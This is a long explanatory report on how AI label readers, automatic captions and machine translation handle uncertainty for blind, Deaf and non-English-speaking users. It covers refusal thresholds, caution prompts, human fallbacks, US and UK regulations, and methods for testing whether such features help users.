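The photos did not come from blind people, and a model wrote the questions, so the rates may differ in a real app. The companies' models in the test were also their smaller, cheaper ones. Results also varied by task. Of the 21 unanswerable questions about text and symbols, the category closest to reading a label, Gemini-3.8-Flash declined 10 unprompted and GPT-5.4-mini declined 6. Every model declined fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions.

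He and Chen also found that the internal activity of two small Qwen models differs clearly between answerable and unanswerable questions, even when the model answers both. They suspect this happens because training mostly rewards models for producing answers. When they trained the smaller model to use this difference to decide whether to answer, it answered or declined appropriately in 86% of cases, up from 57%. The gain was only 4 to 5 percentage points on two other sets of questions, so the training mostly helped with questions similar to those the model was trained on.

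### Prompts that ask for caution

A designer who can't retrain the model can still change the prompt. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered exam questions and documents so that about half of them could no longer be answered. For each model, the table gives the share of answerable exam questions it got right, followed by the share of unanswerable ones it declined.

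| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 61% / 1% | 68% / 5% |
| Prompt also asks for a confidence score | 58% / 27% | 63% / 39% |
| Prompt spells out the consequences of a wrong answer | 60% / 42% | 62% / 37% |
| The model checks its answer in a second step | 38% / 83% | 54% / 62% |

When warned about wrong answers, Claude did almost as well on the answerable questions, but it still answered more than half of the unanswerable ones. The second step caught most of those, but Claude also lost over a third of its correct answers. A designer should therefore try the warning first and add the second step only where wrong answers are very harmful.

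Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models tend to decline to answer when part of the evidence is missing, but try to make sense of evidence that is degraded or contradictory. This is worrying for blind users, whose photos are more likely to show a label with glare on it than no label.

In some tests, caution does more harm than good. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about objects in computer-generated rooms, with some objects hidden behind furniture and "cannot determine" always offered as an option. Telling GPT-5-mini to check first whether the object was visible raised its share of correct refusals from 8.4% to 30.4% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%.

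The rule can be used to decide whether such a prompt is worth using. If 20 out of 100 questions are unanswerable, the prompt prevents 4.4 made-up answers but loses 9.2 right ones. If all the lost answers became refusals, the app gains 3.5 and loses 11 under the penalties for shirts. Under the penalties for doses, it gains 219 and loses the same 11. An app can be set to prompt for more caution about medicine than about clothes, provided it can identify which kind of question it has received.

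### Giving the model a reason to decline

The wording of the invitation to decline also affects when a model stops answering. Fauzan and Surya tested two versions, one saying that the image was too unclear to decide and the other saying only "I don't know". With the first, all the models began declining to answer slightly before the fog had halved their advantage over guessing. With the second, one model kept answering until visibility was about a third lower than that.

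Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested how instructions affect how often models refuse questions that no image could settle. InternVL3-8B refused 27% of them with no instruction, 66% when told to decline if the image gave too little evidence, 58% when told to decline questions that should not be answered, and 33% when told to decline harmful requests. Across the three models tested, the first two instructions raised the refusal rate by 18 to 45 percentage points, and neither was always better. So models respond to the meaning of the instruction, but naming the lack of evidence is not clearly better than a general permission to refuse.

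The position of the instruction about evidence also affected how often the models refused. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused more often when the instruction came after the question, while the two InternVL models refused more often when it came before. Because the effect varies by model, designers need to test the exact prompt on the model they will use.

Suresh and colleagues also trained models to refuse more often, and some of the models' responses both refused and gave an answer. A blind user might then hear that the app can't read the dose and that the dose is 200 mg. Anyone who counts refusals by searching for words such as "can't" would record that response as safe.

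### Gaps in captions and translations

A human transcriber who can't make out a word writes "[inaudible]". Automatic captions could do the same for words with low confidence scores. In the earlier example of a three-minute talk, the system flagged 34 words, 18 of which were right. Replacing all of them would put a gap in the captions about every five seconds. Under the rule, with *b* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, this would be worthwhile only if a wrong word did at least one and a half times as much harm as a right word did good. That seems plausible for numbers, names and "not", but less so for most other words.

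There is little direct evidence on whether readers follow captions better with gaps than with wrong words, but it seems clear that gaps should be visible. When a recogniser drops whispered speech, the caption "[unclear speech]" would at least let a Deaf person in a meeting know to ask the speaker to repeat it.

Withholding whole stretches of captions may also be better than withholding single words, because some services' confidence scores are more reliable over a longer recording. When the average score drops for half a minute, the app could show a notice that the captions have become unreliable.

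Leaving a passage in the original language is the translation equivalent of writing "[inaudible]" in a caption. A patient who sees one English sentence in a Chinese letter knows something is missing and can show that sentence to someone who reads English. This works particularly well for drug names. If Google Translate had left "Coumadin" untranslated instead of writing "soybean", the patient could have compared the word with the name on the box. An app can copy drug names, doses and telephone numbers unchanged without a confidence score.

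Withholding whole sentences is harder, because an app that relied on current tools for marking translation errors would hold back far more good text than bad. In some languages, a score for the whole passage could at least stop severe failures. Otherwise, the sender has to decide whether to withhold the text, using a back-translation or a question table.

### A refusal that helps with the next photo

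A refusal, like a warning, is more useful with a reason. If the system only says "I can't read that", a blind user doesn't know whether to move the phone, turn the bottle or give up. The system can also suggest what to try next, such as "The last digit is in shadow, so turn the bottle towards the light." In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, an article about the evaluation by Karamolegkou and colleagues, Hildebrandt (2026) says future studies should test helping the user take a new photo or ask a better question.

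The app should also refuse more often when it gives good instructions for retaking a photo. Suppose the effort of taking another photo of the shirt counts as −0.1, and having to ask someone if that photo fails counts as a further −0.2. If 30% of users succeed after a bare refusal, refusing is worth −0.1 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.06 on average. If instructions raise the success rate to 70%, it is worth 0.54. Refusing now has a net benefit in both cases, so *h* is negative, and the threshold for answering rises from 0.40 to 0.53 with the bare refusal and to 0.77 with the instructions.

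He and Chen sorted their unanswerable questions by what the photo lacked, and each type requires different advice. The types' shares add up to more than 100% because some photos lacked more than one thing.

| What the photo lacks | Share | What the app could tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail, because the object is too small | 52% | Move the phone closer |
| A clear view, because something is in the way | 44% | Turn the object or move what covers it |
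| Part of the object, which is outside the frame | 11% | Move the phone back or to one side |
| Readable text | 11% | Hold the phone still or add light |
| The object itself | 10% | It isn't in the picture, so point the phone elsewhere |
| Anything that could settle the question | 2% | Another photo won't help |

Photos taken by blind people probably have more problems with framing and blur, so a designer should count the types of problem again in photos from real users.

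The most closely related evidence that a second view helps comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked which of two objects was larger when the camera angle made the smaller one look bigger. Another view raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 51%, while a distance map of the original view raised it only to 33%. Shown five views, GPT-5.4 picked the most informative one 71% of the time. But when it first had to either answer correctly or recognise that it needed another view, it succeeded in only 28.5% of cases. A model may therefore be able to suggest a better photo but fail to notice that one is needed, so the app should check every photo before answering.

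The advice also has to be right. In one method that He and Chen tested, the app inserts the words "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and the model completes the sentence. The method chose correctly between answering and refusing 81% of the time, but only 26% of its full responses were correct when both wrong answers and wrong explanations counted as errors. A blind user who follows a false explanation may well take another useless photo. Simple software checks for blur, darkness or a cut-off label may be safer than the model's explanation.

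Retakes can also make the threshold less effective. If each photo of a difficult label has a 5% chance of producing a wrong reading that scores high enough to pass, the chance of this happening at least once in five photos is about 23%. The app should therefore compare a reading that passes with the earlier ones it withheld, and stop asking for photos after a few attempts.

### Who gets to decide

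Users can object that an app that withholds its best guess is making their decision for them. The objection is serious because *b*, *c* and *h* are the user's gains and losses, which the designer can only estimate. Someone who photographs a medicine box to learn how much to take needs a reliable number, but someone who only wants to know which of two boxes to bring to the pharmacist can live with a mistake. For that second purpose, the threshold may be nearer 0.40 than 0.98. The app receives the same photo in both cases. Many of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed already set their own limits.

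A confident wrong answer also takes the decision away from the user, who doesn't find out. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers behind the 2025 evaluation, told Hildebrandt that AI risks "making people less independent by giving them something they cannot trust". Attaching a warning to the guess may not prevent this, since the Twitter users in the study by MacLeod and colleagues explained such warnings away. Someone who has heard "possibly 200 milligrams" may find it hard to disregard the number.

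A reasonable compromise is for the app to refuse first and let the user override it. For a dose, the app would state what it can't read and what it can, such as the name of the drug, and guess the number only if the user asks. Users could also set the app to be more or less cautious about clothes, food or post. For shirts, where a mistake does little harm, the app can give its guess and add that the light was poor.

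## Passing the task to a person or another channel

A blind user whose app declines to read a medicine label still needs to know the dose, so a refusal is useful only if the user can get the answer another way. The designer has to decide who will provide the answer and what will prompt the user or the app to turn to that person. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

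| Fallback | What usually starts it | Time | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker or sender repeats or rephrases | The user notices something odd | Seconds in a conversation, perhaps days for a letter | An interruption | Nobody new learns anything |
| Someone who can hear or read the source corrects the output | The organiser arranges it in advance | Seconds, while the speech continues | One or more people's full attention | The correctors hear or read everything |
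| A sighted volunteer looks | The user has doubts, or the app declines | The wait for a volunteer, plus the call | Free to the user | A stranger sees what the camera shows |
| A professional interprets, translates or describes | A booking, a legal duty or a user's request | Minutes to days | A fee, which an organisation may pay | An outsider learns the content, usually under a duty of confidentiality |

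### Asking the speaker to repeat

Repetition works best when the speech recogniser failed because of something temporary, such as a cough or a slammed door. If it can't recognise a name, it may well make the same mistake again. In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2026) interviewed 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people about automatic captions of their own speech. Many said they slowed down, over-articulated or rehearsed for the software. One woman said it couldn't recognise some words "no matter how hard I tried", and that such failures made her anxious in work meetings. A text box next to the captions would let a speaker type a difficult name or number instead.

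Speakers who can see the captions may adjust without being asked. Wu and Jain cite earlier research in which hearing speakers slowed down when speech recognition captioned their conversations with deaf people. Slower speech gives readers more time but doesn't necessarily reduce captioning errors.

An app that alerts the speaker to doubtful words has to be selective. In the earlier example of a three-minute talk, the app flagged a word about every five seconds, which is far too often to interrupt someone who is talking. A designer could limit the alerts to names, numbers and negations.

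Someone reading a translated message has to ask for clarification through the same translator that may have caused the problem. The app could offer a few ready-made questions that a bilingual person has checked, such as "Should I do this or avoid it?" The sender would answer "Avoid milk" instead of repeating "Do not take these tablets with milk", so the meaning would no longer depend on the translator handling the word "not" correctly.

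### Hearing people who correct live captions

*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* tested whether people with no captioning experience could correct automatic captions live. Sixty hearing German speakers, most of them computer science students, worked in groups of three. Each group listened to a ten-minute science video and edited a shared transcript as new words appeared. Editing reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to an average of 6.2%, or from about 13 errors a minute to 8. The groups' final error rates ranged from 5.2% to 7.4%.

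The editors still left two-thirds of the errors in place, probably in large part because people speak much faster than they type.

Extra time did not clearly help. Groups whose three editors heard the audio with delays of 0, 10 and 20 seconds finished with an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 6.2% for groups in which everyone heard it at once. Groups in which two people took turns correcting and a third proofread ten seconds behind had the lowest rate, 5.8%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only five groups per set-up, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

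Delay also makes captions less useful. At the video's 135 words a minute, a reader who gets the captions ten seconds late is about 22 words behind the speaker. In the researchers' focus groups, 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people strongly preferred minimal delay because many of them combine captions with lip-reading or hearing. If the app shows the words at once and corrects them later, readers may have moved on before the correction appears. The researchers measured errors in the finished transcript, so live readers would probably avoid fewer than a third of them.

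Editors averaged 44.4 on a workload scale from 0 to 100, while 15 people who only watched the video averaged 13.4. Editors also answered fewer questions about the video correctly (4.0 against 5.5), and 33 of the 60 said they couldn't follow the content at all. A student who corrects captions for a deaf classmate may therefore miss much of the lecture. The researchers recommend dedicated editors who don't need to follow the content themselves.

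It is less certain whether the improvement is large enough for readers. The focus groups watched the same video in four parts, with error rates of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. They found the two more accurate parts significantly easier to understand than the other two, and the researchers concluded that editing can bring captions into the range readers rate well. But 6.2% falls between the 5% and 10% rates, and each part of the video was always shown with the same error rate. The focus groups also did not see the edited captions.

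Participants also valued human involvement for its own sake, and one called written interpreters' mistakes "forgivable". Labelling captions as human-edited might therefore lead readers to trust them more, even though about eight errors a minute remain.

### Corrections that also train the recogniser

The student editors' work improved only one transcript, but Wu and Jain's system, EvolveCaptions, also uses corrections to improve later captions. It captions a deaf person's speech for a hearing partner, who can hear the voice and correct the text. The deaf speaker, who knows what the words should be, can approve, change or undo each correction.

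A language model then writes a short sentence containing the corrected word. For example, if the system wrote "fok" for "fork", the speaker might record "She picked up the fork from the table." The system trains the speaker's own copy of Whisper on the new recordings, which takes less than a minute.

In the study, 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers each read five scripts of about 600 words, and one of six hearing partners corrected the captions. The median word error rate fell from 49.5% on the first script to 34.5% on the fifth, and all 12 speakers improved. The scripts were in random order, and the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between scripts.

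Hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or marks of doubt in a session of about 90 minutes. Speakers recorded a median of four and a half minutes of speech, not counting time spent reading prompts and repeating recordings. Wu and Jain did not use a workload scale, but the partners generally described the effort as manageable. Some saved effort by correcting only recurring errors.

The final captions still had about one error for every three words. The researchers used a small version of Whisper, and a larger one might start with fewer errors. Speakers also read from scripts, so partners didn't have to correct captions while taking part in a real conversation.

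Both groups were more willing to do the work for an important meeting than for a casual chat. Four of the six hearing partners preferred to help people they knew well, and one deaf participant didn't want to burden colleagues or friends. Participants also worried that someone might use their recordings to clone their voices, and wanted to be able to delete the recordings.

These results don't show how well the method would work for a deaf student following a hearing lecturer. Still, a designer could save an editor's corrections of names and technical terms and give them to the recogniser before the next lecture.

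### From an AI description to a sighted person

Blind users can also turn from an AI description to a person. Be My Eyes, which also offers Be My AI, connects them by video with sighted volunteers. Aira, a paid service, connects them with trained agents. The volunteers and agents see whatever the camera shows, which may include the user's home or the name and address on a prescription.

On a video call, the helper can ask the user to turn the bottle until the label is readable. A photo cropped to the label reveals less but doesn't allow this. An app could offer to send the cropped photo first and start a video call only if the helper can't read it.

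The helper should read the label before hearing the AI's answer, because a leading question such as "Does this say 200 milligrams?" can sway a person as well as a model. If the two readings differ, the user can ask the helper to look again. A person is less likely than a second AI model to repeat the first model's mistake, but can still misread the label.

A volunteer also can't judge whether the dose on the label is right for the user. The user needs a pharmacist for that, so an app that recognises a medicine should offer to call one as well as a volunteer.

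The threshold for answering depends on how easily users can get help, so designers should measure how long users wait and how many calls go unanswered, separately by language and time of day. Even if the average wait is short, someone who calls at night and speaks a less common language could wait a long time. The app should also check whether a helper is available before suggesting a call.

### Interpreters and translators in clinics

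In the United States, clinics must have a person check many machine translations. The rules under Section 1557, published in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
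- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions that include drug doses clearly qualify. The requirement applies however good the translation seems, so a high score from a quality estimation model doesn't remove it. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) justified the requirement by citing research that had found unacceptably high error rates. The requirement still applies even though translation models have improved since then.

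The timing is less strict. HHS expects the review "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. This seems to let a clinic give a patient an unreviewed translation and correct it later, perhaps after the patient has taken the wrong dose. To reduce this risk, the clinic can have an interpreter go through the instructions with the patient before the visit ends.

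For spoken conversations, the clinic must offer a qualified interpreter whenever the rules require interpretation. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the rules do not clearly include or exclude AI. A clinic that offers only an interpreting app therefore takes a legal risk.

Relatives are often the quickest and cheapest interpreters, but using them can force a patient to discuss an illness in front of family. eCFR rules prohibit clinics from requiring patients to bring or pay for their own interpreter. A child may interpret only as a temporary measure in an emergency. Outside emergencies, an accompanying adult may interpret only if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present.

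In October 2025, a federal court struck down the gender identity provisions of the 2024 rule that contains these duties, but left the duties in place. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections based on national origin and disability. In July, HHS (2026) ended liability for "disparate impact", meaning practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate, under the separate Title VI civil rights regulations. That may make some language barriers harder to challenge under Title VI regulations, but the duty to review translations is in the Section 1557 rules.

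Deaf patients have different protections. The health rules in eCFR list qualified interpreters and real-time captioning among the aids for communicating with patients with disabilities. The duty to review covers translations, so it doesn't require anyone to check automatic captions of what a doctor says. Regulators do act on failures to communicate with deaf patients, as when HHS (2026) announced an agreement in September with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department.

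### Rules on caption quality

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules in eCFR require US television captions to be accurate, synchronous, complete and properly placed. Words that sound alike must be spelled correctly, so "flour" for "flower" counts as an error even if viewers can work out the meaning. The standards set no minimum accuracy, and the FCC (2014) described them as "non-quantitative". The accompanying best practices show how to calculate accuracy using the example of a programme with 70 errors in 7,000 words, which is 99% accurate. For live programmes, the FCC considers how understandable the captions were overall.

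In August 2026, the FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026) reduced the paperwork for some programme makers and left their captioning duties unchanged.

UK broadcasters must subtitle a set share of their programmes. In *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024), the regulator, Ofcom, clarified that subtitles count towards this quota only if they are good enough. It considers accuracy, timing and readability case by case, for example after a complaint. Its report covering 2025, *Television and on-demand programme services*, recommends "ongoing human oversight" of AI-assisted subtitling tools.

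New UK rules will require the largest streaming services to subtitle at least 80% of their catalogues, according to SCL's *Ofcom consults on new content and accessibility standards for streaming services* (2026). Ofcom's draft code would also make them report each year on the accuracy, timing and readability of their subtitles. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) closed in August, and Ofcom expected to publish the final code later in the year.

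The European Accessibility Act, which has applied in the European Union since June 2025, requires services that give access to television programmes to transmit subtitles with adequate quality and in sync with the sound, but it sets no minimum accuracy for the words.

None of these quality standards requires a person to check every caption before viewers see it. They rely partly on viewers to report problems. A complaint to the FCC must include the programme, the date and time, and a detailed description of the problem. A deaf viewer can describe missing or garbled captions, but not a fluent sentence with the wrong number in it. Programme makers who follow the FCC's best practices also monitor live broadcasts, but only to confirm that captions are present.

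### Errors that never start a fallback

A volunteer can't correct a wrong dose if the user believes it and never calls. The share of errors that a fallback repairs depends on a chain of events, and the user has to notice something wrong before any of the others can happen. Suppose users notice 49% of errors, as they did in the grocery study by Hong and Kacorri. If they ask for help with 80% of these, reach someone 90% of the time and get the right answer 95% of the time, the fallback repairs

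0.49 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.34,

or about a third of all errors. Helpers who never made a mistake would raise this only to 35%. If every user who noticed an error got the right answer, half of the errors would still remain.

An automatic trigger removes some of this dependence on the user. An app can request a human check when its confidence is low, or whenever a mistake would do serious harm. In a made-up example, a clinic translates 1,000 sentences of patient instructions, and 4% of the translations are wrong. Two hundred of the sentences are critical because they contain a dose, a drug name, a warning or the word "not". Eight of these are mistranslated, as are 32 of the other 800. The confidence score flags half of the wrong translations and a tenth of the right ones, and the human reviewer finds every error in the sentences they check.

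| What triggers a review | Sentences reviewed | Critical errors caught | Other errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 116 | 4 of 8 | 16 of 32 |
| Critical content | 200 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 32 |
| Either | 293 | 8 of 8 | 16 of 32 |

Reviewing all critical sentences takes more work in total, but slightly less per critical error caught (25 reviews instead of 29). It also works when the translator assigns high confidence to a wrong translation. If the clinic can't manage 200 reviews, it could check only the critical sentences that also have low confidence. That would take 23 reviews but miss half of the critical errors.

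Reviewing every critical sentence becomes harder to justify as translation improves. If 0.5% of sentences were wrong, a reviewer would check 200 critical ones, on average, to find one error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm an error could cause. It probably is for a wrong dose of a blood thinner, but not for the wrong floor in directions to a clinic. Reviewers who almost never find an error may also start to skim, and would then catch fewer errors than the table assumes.

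A trigger based on stakes depends on the app recognising what is critical. A translation app should search the original text, because a dropped "not" or a mistranslated drug name may not be detectable in the output. A photo app can use the user's question, such as "How many of these should I take?", and can recognise a medicine box even when it can't read the dose. A captioning app has only its own transcript to search, so it may miss a drug name that it transcribed wrongly. For captions, it is safer to base the decision on the setting, for example by booking a professional captioner or a sign language interpreter, whichever the patient prefers, for every medical appointment.

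Neither trigger catches confident errors in material that seems unimportant. Regular checks of random samples can reveal these errors, although usually too late for the person who received the output. Ofcom's *Measuring the quality of live subtitling* set out such a scheme for television. Broadcasters had to measure the speed, delay and errors of live subtitles, including factually misleading ones, in samples that the regulator chose. A clinic could have a translator check 20 routine sentences a week and add any type of harmful error they find to the list of content that always needs review.

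## Testing whether the design helps

To find out whether a feature helps users, a designer has to compare the decisions people make with and without it. A confidence score can prove accurate in testing, and a fallback can always be available, while users still accept as many wrong outputs as before. They may miss the warning, or it may flag only errors they would have caught anyway.

### A procedure

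1. Recruit people who will depend on the output, such as Deaf caption readers, blind users of the app, or readers who don't know the source language. Note their reading level, any remaining sight or hearing, and their experience with similar tools.
2. Collect outputs from real use and have someone with access to the source mark each one as right or wrong. Include the correct outputs, and keep the share of wrong ones close to what users will meet.
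3. Split the outputs into two sets. Each participant judges one set with the feature and the other without it. Vary the order and swap the sets between participants, so that every output appears both ways.
4. Give participants a task, such as choosing which can to open, and let them check outputs as they normally would. Record whether they accept each output, reject it or ask for help, and don't reveal the right answers until the end.
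5. Time each decision, and ask how much effort the task took.
6. Ask about trust and preference last.

The swap in step 3 avoids the main flaw in Shiver's colour experiment, in which each kind of caption always went with the same story. The task in step 4 keeps participants from just looking for errors, which the people who compared nine image descriptions were asked to do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) found that results from artificial tasks did not reliably carry over to real decisions, in which people can choose how much attention to give the AI. If a wrong output could hurt someone, participants should describe what they would do rather than do it.

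### Twenty readings, five of them wrong

In a made-up test, a blind user judges 20 label readings, 5 of which are wrong. The user then judges 20 similar readings that each begin with a warning that AI makes mistakes, and 20 more in which the app also gives a second model's reading whenever it contradicts the first.

| | No feature | General warning | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings accepted | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
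| Correct readings rejected | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Right decisions | 15 of 20 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

The general warning made the user more suspicious of all readings, both correct and wrong. The user caught three errors instead of two, but also rejected twice as many correct readings and made fewer right decisions overall. A designer who tested only the wrong readings would see only the extra error caught and conclude that the warning had helped.

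Signal detection theory separates suspicion from the ability to tell right from wrong. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs the user rejects, *F* the share of correct outputs the user rejects, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means the user rejects more readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies these formulas to people who check AI output. It recommends adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, because *z* is infinite when someone catches every error or none. With this correction, *H* without a feature is 2.5/6 = 0.42 and *F* is 2.5/16 = 0.16, so *d′* is −0.21 + 1.01 = 0.80.

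| | No feature | General warning | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.68 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Both features made the user more willing to reject, by almost the same amount, but only the second reading improved discrimination.

The general warning could still be worth having for doses. It prevented one accepted error but caused two extra rejections, so it does more good than harm if accepting a wrong dose is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

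Accuracy alone can also mislead. Someone who accepted all 20 readings would be right 75% of the time, the same as the user with no feature, without catching any errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the related point that a general tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. Designers should therefore report both how often users accept wrong readings and how often they reject correct ones.

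Studies of misinformation have found that people can become more distrustful without getting better at judging what is true. According to *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, people who played a game about fake news got better at spotting false headlines (an effect of 0.33 standard deviations) but also became more distrustful (0.34). They did not become significantly better at telling true news from false. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. Blind participants who rated image descriptions as less reliable after hearing nine of them could have been judging the descriptions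 better or just become more doubtful in general.

### Why the share of errors matters

Suppose 5% of the app's readings are wrong in real use, not 25%. If the user kept rejecting correct and wrong readings at the same rates as in the test, accuracy would be 84% without a feature and 73% with the general warning. The warning would lower accuracy by 12 percentage points instead of 5, because there would be more correct readings to reject.

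In practice the rates would change too. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target in pictures missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same effect among professionals who read mammograms. They found cancers in a test where half of the cases had cancer, but missed the same cancers in what they took to be their normal work, where only 1% of cases did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that false alarms, by contrast, increased as targets became more common.

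Some of this is reasonable, because users should need stronger evidence to reject an output when errors are rarer. With W and R as before, the evidence should favour an error by a factor of at least 3 × R/W when a quarter of the outputs are wrong, and at least 19 × R/W when a twentieth are. A participant who notices many wrong outputs will therefore sensibly become more suspicious than at home. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests that the scepticism found in some misinformation studies may come from their high share of false items.

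A test with a realistic error rate takes a long time, because a participant would meet only one error in every 20 readings. A designer could first compare several designs on material with extra errors, then test the best one at the real rate.

The real error rate also affects whether a feature is worth the user's time. Suppose the second reading adds 10 seconds to each label. In the test, a user would then listen for 200 extra seconds to catch two more errors, or 100 seconds per error. At a 5% error rate and the same catch rates, the user would listen for 500 extra seconds per additional error caught, which seems acceptable for medicine labels but not for soup labels.

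### Judges who can see, hear or read the source

People who can check outputs against the source are poor stand-ins for users who cannot. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors fluent in Spanish noticed every kind of translation error, while those who knew no Spanish did not reliably notice any. A designer who tested only bilingual visitors would have concluded that readers need little help noticing errors.

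Sighted people's opinions can be misleading even when no errors are involved. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, had 16 blind and low-vision people and 59 sighted people rate descriptions of pictures in Wikipedia articles. The two groups' ratings were correlated on every question, whether or not the sighted raters could see the picture. But blind participants tended to rate longer descriptions more highly, and sighted participants did not. A designer who relied on the sighted ratings might cut details that blind readers want. (Someone hunting for a TV remote may well want the short version.)

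Automatic scores have similar limits. *CANVAS* cites research in which they only weakly matched blind people's preferences among descriptions written by models.

It is a mistake to ask users something that only a person with access to the source can answer. *VideoA11y* (2025) asked 40 blind and low-vision people to rate the accuracy of video descriptions on a ten-point scale. The six who could see nothing at all could notice when a description clashed with the soundtrack, but otherwise their high ratings mean only that the descriptions sounded believable.

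Preference and trust ratings are weak evidence that a feature helps, though they are useful for finding out whether people will keep it switched on. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, a 2020 paper on AI explanations, found that neither trust nor preference predicted how well people performed on real decisions. In the meeting study by Berke and colleagues, caption readers liked the idea of marking doubtful words until they saw it. Even confidence-weighted accuracy can rise when people become more confident but no more accurate.

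### Three caption scores and 4,832 ratings

Caption quality can also be measured without users, by computing a score from the transcript. Thompson and colleagues compared three such scores with viewers' ratings. One of them, word error rate, counts every wrong word equally, while the other two weight errors by how much they matter.

- *ACE2* (Automated Caption Evaluation, second version) uses a language model to estimate how important the misrecognised word was in its sentence, and how far the wrong word is from it in meaning. A higher score means worse captions.
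- *NER* (number, edition, recognition) relies on trained evaluators who compare the captions with the video and grade each error as minor or major. They also count missing speaker labels and bad punctuation. A perfect score is 100, and 98 counts as good.

Kafle and Huenerfauth used the caption about the "relief worker" as an example when they introduced the original ACE. That caption and the one that only drops small words both have a word error rate of 25%, but the first has an ACE score of 0.65 and the second 0.28.

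Thompson and colleagues recorded 70 clips from live US television. Each had four versions: the broadcast captions with their original delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds; the same captions in time with the sound; automatic captions in time with the sound; and automatic captions two seconds late. The 216 participants, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, each rated 16 clips, and 86 of them came back to rate another 16, for a total of 302 responses and 4,832 rated clips.

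| Captions | Quality (out of 7) | Understanding (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, in time | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcast, original delay | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic, in time | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic, two seconds late | 4.81 | 5.49 |

The scores did not match viewers' judgements of which captions were better. The broadcast captions had an average word error rate of 33.8% and the automatic ones 17.2%, yet viewers rated them almost the same when both were in time. The automatic captions also scored better on ACE2, while the broadcast captions scored slightly better on NER.

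The next table shows how well each score tracked differences between clips, using only the captions that were in time. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect match. NER's correlations are positive because a higher NER score means better captions.

| Score | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Squaring these correlations shows that word error rate accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings between broadcast clips, but only 15% between automatically captioned ones. Weighting the errors, as NER does, did not predict ratings any better for either kind of caption, which is surprising given how much work NER takes.

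The correlation for word error rate may have fallen partly because word error rate varied less among the automatic captions, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for NER scores fell too, even though those scores varied slightly more among the automatic captions.

Another possibility is that viewers didn't notice the fluent errors in automatic captions. In that case, people who can hear some of the sound should have marked these captions down. Instead, hearing and hard-of-hearing participants preferred automatic captions more strongly than deaf participants did. But these groups also minded delay more, and the broadcast captions had longer delays, so the comparison doesn't settle whether viewers missed the errors.

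Thompson and colleagues take viewers' experience as the standard and conclude that the scores don't measure it adequately. That is surely right for comfort and readability. But when a fluent sentence contains a wrong number, the viewers' rating could be less accurate than the score, and only asking viewers about the number would show whether it is. Ratings also reflect much besides errors. In an earlier study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, viewers found problems even with high-quality captions.

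The original test of ACE had looked far more promising. ACE had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings from 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, compared with 0.11 for word error rate. But Kafle and Huenerfauth showed participants the correct text above the captions, so they could see every error. All the captions also had word error rates between 25% and 30%, which left little variation that could correlate with the ratings. The test showed that ACE can predict how bad an error seems to people who know about it, but caption readers usually don't know that an error has occurred.

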